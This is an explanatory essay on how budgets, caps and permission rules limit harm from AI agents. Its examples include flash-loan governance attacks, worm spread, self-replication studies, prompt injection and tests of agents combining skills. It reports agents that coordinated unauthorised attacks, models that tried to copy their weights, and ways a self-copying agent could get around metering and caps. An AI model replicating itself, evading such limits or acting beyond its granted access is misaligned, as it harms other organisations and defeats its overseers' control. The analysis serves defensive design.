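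CertiK puts the attacker's share of the vote at more than 78%, and *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) puts it at 80%. The founders cited 67% on the day of the attack, roughly the share the attacker needed.

*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that the total loss was about $182 million, but the attacker made only about $76 million. The founders explained that the $182 million includes the value of the Beans themselves, while the $76 million counts only other assets. The Bean fell from $1 to $0.22 after the attack, so much of what depositors lost never reached the attacker.

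If r is the attacker's share of the vote, the harm from an emergency proposal is roughly

F(r) = 0 if r is below 2/3

F(r) = $182 million if r is 2/3 or more

All the harm occurs when the vote share rises from 66% to 67%, so an earlier rise, such as from 50% to 51%, does none. Anyone who assessed each vote separately would conclude that votes are harmless, as with the lorries on the bridge. In November 2023 an attacker tried to take over another project, Indexed Finance, and narrowly lost the vote. Feichtinger and colleagues say the project escaped by luck, because the attacker had bought too few tokens.

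The formula leaves out Beanstalk's ordinary voting route, which needed only a majority. A flash loan would not have worked there because the borrower could not hold the votes until voting closed. Someone who bought the tokens and kept them could have used that route.

### One cap or many

Suppose Beanstalk's existing depositors have 100 votes, and every new deposit creates new votes. An attacker who starts with none needs 200 new votes to hold two-thirds of the resulting 300. Suppose the software then counts at most 150 votes in total from deposits less than a day old. The attacker can have at most 150 votes out of 250, or 60%, so the emergency proposal fails however much money they borrow.

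This is a pooled budget, and it doesn't require estimating the harm per vote. But if existing depositors with 17 votes join the attacker, the group has 167 of 250 votes, just over two-thirds. A cap on old and new votes together would prevent this, but then no emergency proposal could ever pass, so the system's designer has to decide which votes to trust. The cap would also have to be below half to stop people who hold their new tokens until an ordinary vote closes.

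A separate cap on each account gives much less protection. If each account can cast at most 10 votes, the attacker needs 20 accounts. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that blockchains identify people only by their addresses, and one person can create many addresses. The accounts could also belong to 20 different people who agree to share the proceeds.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Compound, a lending service, in which 29 addresses gathered more than 680,000 voting tokens in the months before a vote in July 2024. People on Compound's forum suspected the attackers of holding about 325,000. More than 80% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. A cap of 25,000 votes per address would not have changed the result,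 because 29 addresses could still have cast up to 725,000.

A waiting period avoids the need to identify people. If people can vote only with tokens they already held when the proposal appeared, a flash loan is useless. But a waiting period would not have stopped the Compound attackers, who bought or borrowed their tokens over about four months.

Compound's voters responded by giving someone the power to veto proposals. Pahari and colleagues found ten attacks in which somebody acquired tokens to win a vote. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could block the proposal. A veto doesn't depend on counting votes correctly, but like the freeze after the Cetus theft, it relies on a few people with special powers to pay attention. In one of the successful attacks, the person with the veto did not use it.

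### The Morris worm

In November 1988 a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, spread across the internet, which then mainly connected research institutions. *Computer Security* (1989), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, calls it a virus, though most people now call it a worm because it spread by itself. The program infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. University experts removed it from most sites within two days.

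The worm kept copying itself, and the copies used so much computing capacity that they clogged the machines. GAO found that the attack used up processing and staff time but did no permanent damage. It added that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage.

A limit on Morris's own use of computers would have done little, because the copies ran on other people's machines. Nobody could have set a pooled limit either. The internet consisted of more than 500 networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*. GAO's *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989) lists the lack of a central point for security among the weaknesses that helped the worm spread.

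### How many copies to expect

Mathematicians describe this kind of spread as a branching process. Suppose there are s copies at the start, and each copy makes R further copies on average before somebody removes it. The first generation has s copies, the second has s × R on average, the third has s × R², and so on. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and the expected total is

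s + sR + sR² + … = s / (1 − R)

| R | Expected total from 10 copies | Expected total from 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 or more | No finite limit | No finite limit |

When R is below 1, a budget for starting copies works in the ordinary way. At R = 0.9, each starting copy leads to 10 copies on average, including itself, and the totals from different starting copies can be added together. If each copy does $5 of damage, then k is $50 per starting copy, and a budget of 10 starting copies limits the expected damage to $500.

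A small error in R can cause a large error in k. If somebody estimates R at 0.9 and the true figure is 10% higher, the total is ten times the estimate. If the true figure is 12% higher, R is above 1 and the formula no longer gives a limit, so only the number of vulnerable machines limits the total. GAO counted more than 60,000 computers on the 1988 internet, so the worm reached at most about a tenth of them.

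Once R is above 1, the size of the starting budget mainly affects the timing. If every copy makes two more, a single copy leads to more than 6,000 in twelve rounds of copying, while ten copies reach that number in nine rounds.

The starting number of copies can still affect whether the process takes off, because a few copies may all fail by chance. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of making two more and a 40% chance of making none, so that R is 1.2. A process that starts with one copy has a one in three chance of never dying out, while one that starts with ten has a 98% chance. A very small starting budget therefore gives some protection, but the protection disappears quickly as the budget grows.

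### Copies that pay their own way

Typed budgets would limit a self-copying program if every copy had to draw on the original allowance. If a copy costs at least $1 to run and the program starts with $100, there can be at most 100 copies whatever the value of R, even if each copy tries to make five more. Khan's library already works this way for helper agents.

R matters when copies find their own resources. The worm's copies used the computers they infected. An AI agent might also use a stolen password or money it had earned. Suppose a copy costs $10 a day to run and earns $11. After ten days it has saved enough to pay for another copy's first day without drawing on its owner's budget. The owner's records could be accurate and still omit most of the activity.

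A rule that counts every dollar the agent spends, wherever it came from, would restore the limit. But the rule would work only if the agent's payments went through the system that does the counting, and an agent with a separate account could bypass that system.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. In each period, an agent succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of all agents disappear because someone shuts them down or their resources run out. An agent lasts 1/μ periods on average, so

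R = κ × q / μ

If each agent has a 10% chance per period of adding one agent, and a fifth of the agents disappear each period, R is 0.5. Shutting agents down twice as fast halves R. If agents work independently, the population grows or shrinks according to R, whatever its starting size.

A larger group of agents that work together may be better at breaking in, in which case the starting number matters again. Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% of the time to replace its losses, so it shrinks. With the same agents and the same defences, a group of more than about 463 would succeed often enough to grow.

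A cap on the number of cooperating agents would then work like the cap on new votes and would need pooling for the same reason. The threshold is hard to locate, though. In the same example, doubling the parameter for how much agents gain from working together lowers the threshold from 463 to 86.

Crawley and Tanaka chose these figures for illustration and do not claim that any current group of agents is near such a threshold. They recommend that companies increase the number of agents gradually and measure how their abilities grow. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover teams of at most 16 agents. The model also assumes that larger groups are no easier to detect and that there are always more computers to break into. Relaxing either assumption would make growth harder.

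### What tests of AI models have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of tests to measure whether AI models have the skills to copy themselves. The tests cover getting a model's weights, getting computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

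AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at simplified versions of the early steps, which are getting money and computing power, but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running.

These tests measure the skills one at a time. A model that passes each of five steps 60% of the time would get through all five only 8% of the time if the steps were independent. AISI also warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try.

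In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the steps together by telling each model to break into a server, copy an AI model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy running. The results below leave out runs in which the model refused.

| Model tested | Released | Model it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
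| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen3.5 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen3.5 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen3.5 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen3.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen3.5 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | Itself | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their companies' computers, so they copied a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. The spread took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

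The researchers made the task easy. Each server had one simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add, and they told the agent which server to attack. An agent on the open internet would have to find vulnerable machines with chips powerful enough to run it. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test it.

For the same reason, a success rate of 33% is not enough to calculate R. If each copy of Qwen3.6-27B found one such server to attack, R would be a third, and ten starting copies would lead to 15 in total. If each copy found four, R would be 1.33, and only the number of servers would limit the total. These figures assume that every working copy can attack other servers as well as the original did. When Air and colleagues required the new copy to start the next attack itself, two other Qwen models succeeded only 6% of the time.

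Researchers disagree about how to read the earlier evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares RepliBench with another study from 2025, in which models copied themselves onto machines they could already use. It counts the RepliBench results as weak evidence against the ability to self-replicate and the other study as weak evidence for it. Neither study shows a model that keeps copying itself despite realistic obstacles, such as having to find resources and avoid detection. Air and colleagues' demonstration fills part of that gap by including the break-in and repeated copying, but it leaves out the search for targets and any attempt to remove the copies.

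Air and colleagues report that in AISI's evaluations no model tried to copy itself without being instructed to, although models have tried to copy their weights in tests designed to tempt them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process keeps shutting down the service an agent is supposed to maintain. The dangers the paper lists include an agent ignoring its resource quota or an instruction not to spread.

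Agents have already used resources that nobody granted them. In 2026, according to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI's agents set up a message board on the company's internal systems. They used it to share weaknesses they had found and to coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems. A budget for the agents' own computing would have recorded their computing work, but not what they gained access to.

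### Metering from outside

An agent that leaves its owner's accounts still has to run on a machine that somebody owns, so outside organisations could restore some of the missing limits. Cloud companies could cap how much computing a new customer can buy, and banks could limit what an unverified account can spend. AI companies could cap the use of each access key, so that a stolen key could support only a few agents. RepliBench includes identity checks and cloud purchases because a model would have to get through both.

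These caps can be good enough for self-copying programs even if they miss some copies, provided that they bring R well below 1. Suppose R would be 1.5 without them. If they prevent 40% of new copies, R falls to 0.9, and ten starting copies lead to an expected total of 100. If they prevent only 30%, R is 1.05, and the expected total has no finite limit.

Separate caps have the same weakness here as in voting, because an agent could open accounts with many cloud companies. To enforce a pooled cap, the companies would have to recognise that the accounts belong to the same agent, which is difficult if the agent uses a different name for each.

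*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes rules for agents that are allowed to copy themselves. The organisation that deploys an agent would decide in advance how many copies it may make and which machines they may run on. Some limits would apply to the whole collection of agents, so making another copy would not create another allowance. This legal version of a pooled budget could work well for companies that follow the rules, and the proposal would also let the law hold someone liable for unregistered copies. But a copy on a hacked computer will not register itself, so somebody else has to find it. The proposal would therefore require registered agents to report any unregistered ones they encounter.

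The owner of a hacked machine is best placed to limit how much data it sends out. In Air and colleagues' tests, one of the models took up about 119 gigabytes, and making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If the infected machine could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying that model would take about 12 days. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a security report that Air and colleagues cite, so many would notice before the first copy was complete.

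However, in some of the successful runs, the agent had the new machine download the same model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, instead of sending it from the first machine. A cap on the first machine's outgoing data would not have slowed that download. Hugging Face or the owner of the new machine would have to set the limit, and the owner may not know that anything is wrong.

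## Access rights: permissions that are dangerous in combination

An agent's owner can cap how much data it sends, and can also grant or refuse it permission to send anything at all. Permissions don't add up the way money does. Reading a file doesn't use up the permission to read it, and granting the same permission twice changes nothing. But two different permissions can together allow something that neither allows alone, like the two keys to the safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) shows formally that two components can each be correct and still produce a dangerous new ability when combined.

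Could we give each permission a price and cap the total? This works for a single forbidden combination. If three permissions cost 1 unit each and all others are free, a budget of 2 allows any two of the three but not all of them. With more than one forbidden combination, there may be no prices that work. Suppose a company doesn't want any agent to both read customer records and email outsiders, or to both approve payments and make them. It does want one agent that reads records and approves refunds, and another that makes payments and emails receipts. Let r, e, a and m be the prices of reading, emailing, approving and making payments, and let B be the budget. The company needs

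r + e > B and a + m > B (the forbidden pairs)

r + a ≤ B and m + e ≤ B (the permitted pairs)

Adding up the first line gives a total of more than 2B for the four weights, while adding up the second gives at most 2B. No set of weights can satisfy both lines, but a list of the two forbidden pairs enforces the rule the company wants.

### Private data, outside text and a way to send

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to text that outsiders may have written, and the ability to send information out. An outsider can use an agent with all three to steal the data.

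This is possible because language models follow instructions in the text they read and cannot reliably tell their owner's instructions from an outsider's. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this. If the agent has no private data, there is nothing to steal. If it reads only trusted text, an outsider cannot give it instructions, and if it cannot send anything, the data stays where it is.

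All three permissions are ordinary, and an assistant that manages someone's email needs each of them. Willison points out that people often create this combination themselves by installing tools from different suppliers, none of whom can know what else is installed. A single tool can also have all three. For example, a tool for GitHub, where programmers share code, could read public posts, open private projects and publish changes.

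Willison distrusts products advertised as blocking 95% of attacks. Even at that rate, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers can also learn from their failures. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study of 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but attackers who adapted to them got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

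### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, four months after Willison's first post, turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
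- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta's example is an email assistant. Its designers could let it read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A. They could keep it away from sensitive data and systems, for instance by running it in a test environment, which removes B. Or they could require a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient before it is sent, which restricts C.

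The rule resembles a budget of two, but it counts kinds of access instead of amounts, so reading 10,000 private emails uses no more of the budget than reading one.

An agent that needs all three properties in one session may still have them under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. An agent can also switch which two properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could start by browsing the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The outside text is still in its memory, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

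Willison welcomed the rule because it covers more than theft, but he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy input with the ability to change things. He argued that an agent with this pair can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter much to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

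Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but someone must then decide correctly which systems are sensitive. The rule also addresses only prompt injection. An agent with just B and C can still delete a live database by mistake, as happened at PocketOS, and Meta lists agents' mistakes among the dangers the rule doesn't cover. Meta also accepts that people may approve requests without reading them, and that some popular uses, such as agents working unattended in the background, will be hard to fit within the rule.

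### Sessions and teams

How well a per-session limit works depends on how a session is defined. If an agent reads private data, gives up that permission and then gains access to the internet, it never holds both permissions at once, but it still remembers the data. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) therefore proposes that a session stay marked as having had access to private data, for example, after the permission ends. Helper agents inherit these marks, and an agent cannot clear them by requesting a new session. The system checks for forbidden combinations before it calculates any cost, so it can refuse a request even if the cost would be low. The method assumes that the session's memory is erased when the session ends, and it cannot track data that the agent has passed to an unrelated party.

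*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar check when a company grants permissions. In its example, no agent may both read the company's database and send external email. If an agent's proposed permissions include both, the software removes the email permission.

Teams of agents need a check on the whole group, for the same reason that separate budgets need pooling. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a team that pays a firm's suppliers. One agent reads the suppliers' emails but cannot pay anyone, and another makes payments but cannot open the mailbox. Each could pass the Rule of Two, but because the agents exchange messages, text from a supplier's email can reach the agent that makes payments and influence a payment.

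Alhindi's system runs on seL4, a small operating-system core whose designers have proved that it enforces permissions correctly in certain configurations. Before the agents start, the builder lists every tool each one can use and every pair that can exchange work. Software can then trace where information could travel and find dangerous combinations of permissions spread across several agents. This method works because the links between agents cannot change while the system is running, so it suits a fixed job such as paying invoices better than a team that has to reorganise itself.

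On AgentDojo, a standard test of whether outside text can misdirect agents, limiting permissions this way reduced successful attacks from 48% to 7%, and the agents still completed their tasks. Even when the attacker controlled the agent's own code, seL4 blocked 73% of attacks.

### Skills tested alone and together

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents do when they combine permissions. Its benchmark, SCR-Bench, uses "skills", packages of instructions and code that people install to give an agent new abilities. Companies usually review skills one at a time.

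One of its three tests uses 150 pairs of skills. In each pair, the first skill can only look things up, and the second can change things, such as device settings or access rights. The researchers ran each pair five times per model with neither skill, with each skill alone, and with both. They counted a run as harmful only if the second skill changed the specific thing the first had found. No run was harmful when the agent had neither skill or only the lookup skill. The table gives the other results for tasks that didn't tell the agent to combine the skills.

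| Model | Harmful runs, second skill alone | Harmful runs, both skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% |

The 1.4% figure follows largely from the scoring rule, because an agent with one skill can hardly meet a definition of harm that requires both. This makes the contrast with 33.6% less surprising. The differences between models are more informative, because all nine had the same pairs of permissions but their rates of harm ranged from zero to more than 90%.

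In a second test, agents decided whether to install a harmful skill, with or without an endorsement from another skill that looked like a security reviewer. This test gives better evidence of interaction than the first, because the harmful outcome was possible without the endorsement. Across 401 trials per model, agents installed the harmful skill 1.1% of the time on average without the endorsement and 83.9% of the time with it. With the endorsement, Claude Opus 4.6 installed it in 25% of trials, and Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 installed it in all of them.

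The third test asked ten models to approve or refuse risky requests in 118 cases, in areas such as finance and personnel. The models approved 15.7% of requests when given unrelated background text, 27.0% when given an ordinary description of a related task, and 34.0% when given a strongly worded assessment from an advisory skill. The rise from 15.7% to 27.0% shows the effect of context, because the prompt with the ordinary task description did not set up any sequence of skills.

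Weaker advice had less effect. In a subset of 52 cases, the approval rate was 18.4% with plain findings from an advisory skill, 14.6% with unrelated text, and 35.1% with the ordinary task description. In the full set of cases, related context lowered approvals for two of the ten models.

These tests all ran in mock environments, with simulated files, services and approvals. Xie and colleagues also chose pairs of skills that could do harm together, so 33.6% is not an estimate for two skills picked at random. Real systems may have other safeguards, and they recommend repeating the tests in larger registries and more realistic settings.

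Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, examined how common risky pairs are among publicly shared skills. They used software to label the permissions, such as reading files or sending data, of 1,520 skills from a registry called ClawHub. On their own, 651 of these skills contained none of ten forbidden combinations of permissions. The software flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills as completing a forbidden combination.

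After a human audit of 200 flagged cases, Wang and colleagues estimated that only about 18% of these flags were real. They roughly project that 4% of all the pairs, or about 8,600, are risky. If a user's 20 skills were chosen at random from the 651, about 8 of the 190 possible pairs would be risky.

The outcome again depended on the model. When the researchers directly requested a particular harmful action, Claude Haiku 4.5 at least began it in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison, models complied most often when no skills were installed. The agent apparently needed only its built-in tools, so a check that covers only installed skills can miss permissions the agent already has.

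### Types that record permissions

A type checker can apply rules about combinations of permissions before a program runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents write their actions as short programs in Scala 3. Each permission is a value, and code needs that value to do anything outside itself, such as write to a file. The compiler records which permissions each piece of code can reach.

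The type `String -> String` describes a function that turns one text into another and uses no permissions. The type `String ->{f} String` describes one that may also use the permission `f`. Suppose `f` allows writing to an ordinary file, and the agent has to process a secret:

```
val secret: Classified[String] = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)           // accepted
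secret.map(text => { f.write(text); text })    // rejected: uses f
```

`Classified` is a wrapper around the secret. The agent can apply a function to the contents with `map`, but the result stays wrapped, and `map` accepts only functions that use no permissions. Converting the secret to capital letters uses none, so `map` allows it. The compiler rejects the last line because it would copy the secret to the ordinary file.

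When the checker combines two pieces of code, it takes the union of their permissions. If one piece uses {f} and the other uses {f, net}, the combined code uses {f, net}, however many times each permission appears. Khan's typed dollar cap, by contrast, must track amounts. A set also shows whether someone holds both keys to the safe, which a total could not.

The compiler can therefore forbid a combination. In an example from *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026), a function accepts only tasks that use the network and no other permission, so a task that reads a secret file and sends it over the network doesn't compile. The paper's extension to Scala also lets a programmer exclude a whole category of permissions, including any added later. A computer has checked the proof that the rules work in a simplified version of the language.

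Rules about data flows can be less restrictive than rules about sets of permissions. A rule about sets might stop an agent from having both secret files and a network connection. The `Classified` wrapper lets it have both, as long as the secret doesn't reach the network. With it, an agent could compare confidential contracts, have a trusted local model summarise the differences, and save the summary for its user without seeing the contracts' text. Odersky and colleagues point out that a sandbox, which limits the files and websites a program can reach, would miss a leak between two permitted steps. An agent allowed to read a private file and contact a cloud service could send the file to the service without exceeding either permission.

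They tested this protection with two models, each in 131 trials that tried to extract secrets from a software project. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without it, the secrets stayed out of the output in 98.5% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91.6% with MiniMax M2.5. The difference was largest in 11 trials where the user's own request was malicious. Without the wrapper, the secrets stayed out of MiniMax's output in only 27% of those trials.

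The protection did not generally make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99% of the legitimate tasks with the wrapper and 83% without it, though the researchers think limits on time and steps may partly explain the lower figure. On a customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when writing typed programs than when using ordinary tools. On a software-repair benchmark, one model solved 41.7% of the problems with typed programs and 43.3% without.

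### Harm that the checker permits

In a further test on AgentDojo, one attack out of 1,926 counted as a success. A user had asked an agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had put a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. No rule forbade showing public reviews to the user, so the type checker allowed it. The harm here was trivial, but the checker would also allow a dangerous message sent through a permitted channel.

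Permitted actions can also be wrong. The agent that approves payments in Alhindi's system can approve a false invoice, and no permission check will catch the mistake. Splitting approval and payment between two agents makes it harder for the mistake to lead to a payment, but both agents may accept the same false document.

The compiler checks only effects that go through the permissions it knows about. If an agent is allowed to start another program, that program runs outside the checked code and can do whatever the operating system allows. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific commands and adding a sandbox. Their guarantee also relies on the compiler, the code library and the trusted local model. The guarantee doesn't cover timing, so a program could reveal something about a secret by how long it takes to process that secret.

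Another gap is that the types can help only if sensitive files are labeled correctly. In the PocketOS case, the access token that the agent found on disk was text, and a type checker would have handled it like any other text. If the agent's task required permission to contact Railway, the agent could have sent the token with a deletion request unless somebody had marked the file containing it as classified.

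### Counting paths

We can add risks if we measure them for sequences of skills instead of single permissions. Xie and colleagues call such a sequence a path and calculate its risk as a × q, where a is the chance that the agent follows the path and q is the chance that doing so causes harm. If an agent follows a path in 10% of tasks, and 2% of those end in harm, the path's risk is 0.2% per task.

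As with the risk budget for agents that create further agents, the sum of the paths' risks is an upper limit on the chance of any harm, whether or not the failures are independent. But the number of paths grows quickly. If no skill appears twice in a path, 20 skills give 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples. Order matters because an agent can leak a private file in a message only if it reads the file first. The last column assumes that every path has a risk of 1 in 10,000.

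| Skills in the path | Number of paths | Sum of the risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 380 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 6,840 | 68.4% |
| 4 | 116,280 | 1,163% |

The last sum exceeds 100%, so it is a correct upper limit but a useless one. The true risk may be far lower than any of these sums. If all the failures had one shared cause, the risk could be as low as 1 in 10,000. Xie and colleagues give a formula that treats the paths as independent, and for the triples it gives about 50%. They describe it as an approximation and don't claim that real failures are independent, so only the sum is a safe limit.

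Someone also has to estimate the risk of each path. To keep the total risk from pairs and triples below 1%, the average risk per path must be below about 1.4 in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence for a single path would take more than 2 million test runs without harm. SCR-Bench ran each of its 150 pairs five times per model, and five harmless runs are consistent with a true risk of up to 45%. The estimates also depend on the task, because a sequence that makes no sense in one task may be the obvious choice in another.

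Testing the whole agent takes far fewer runs. About 300 runs without harm are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the total risk is below 1% for tasks like those in the test. But an attacker can choose an unusual task that the result doesn't cover, and the result no longer applies once somebody installs another skill. A 21st skill adds 40 ordered pairs and 1,140 ordered triples.

Rules about sets and flows can reduce the number of paths. If the 20 skills are in four groups of five, and no information can pass between groups, only 80 ordered pairs and 240 ordered triples remain. Somebody still has to estimate those 320 risks, and adding a sixth skill to any group adds 70 more.
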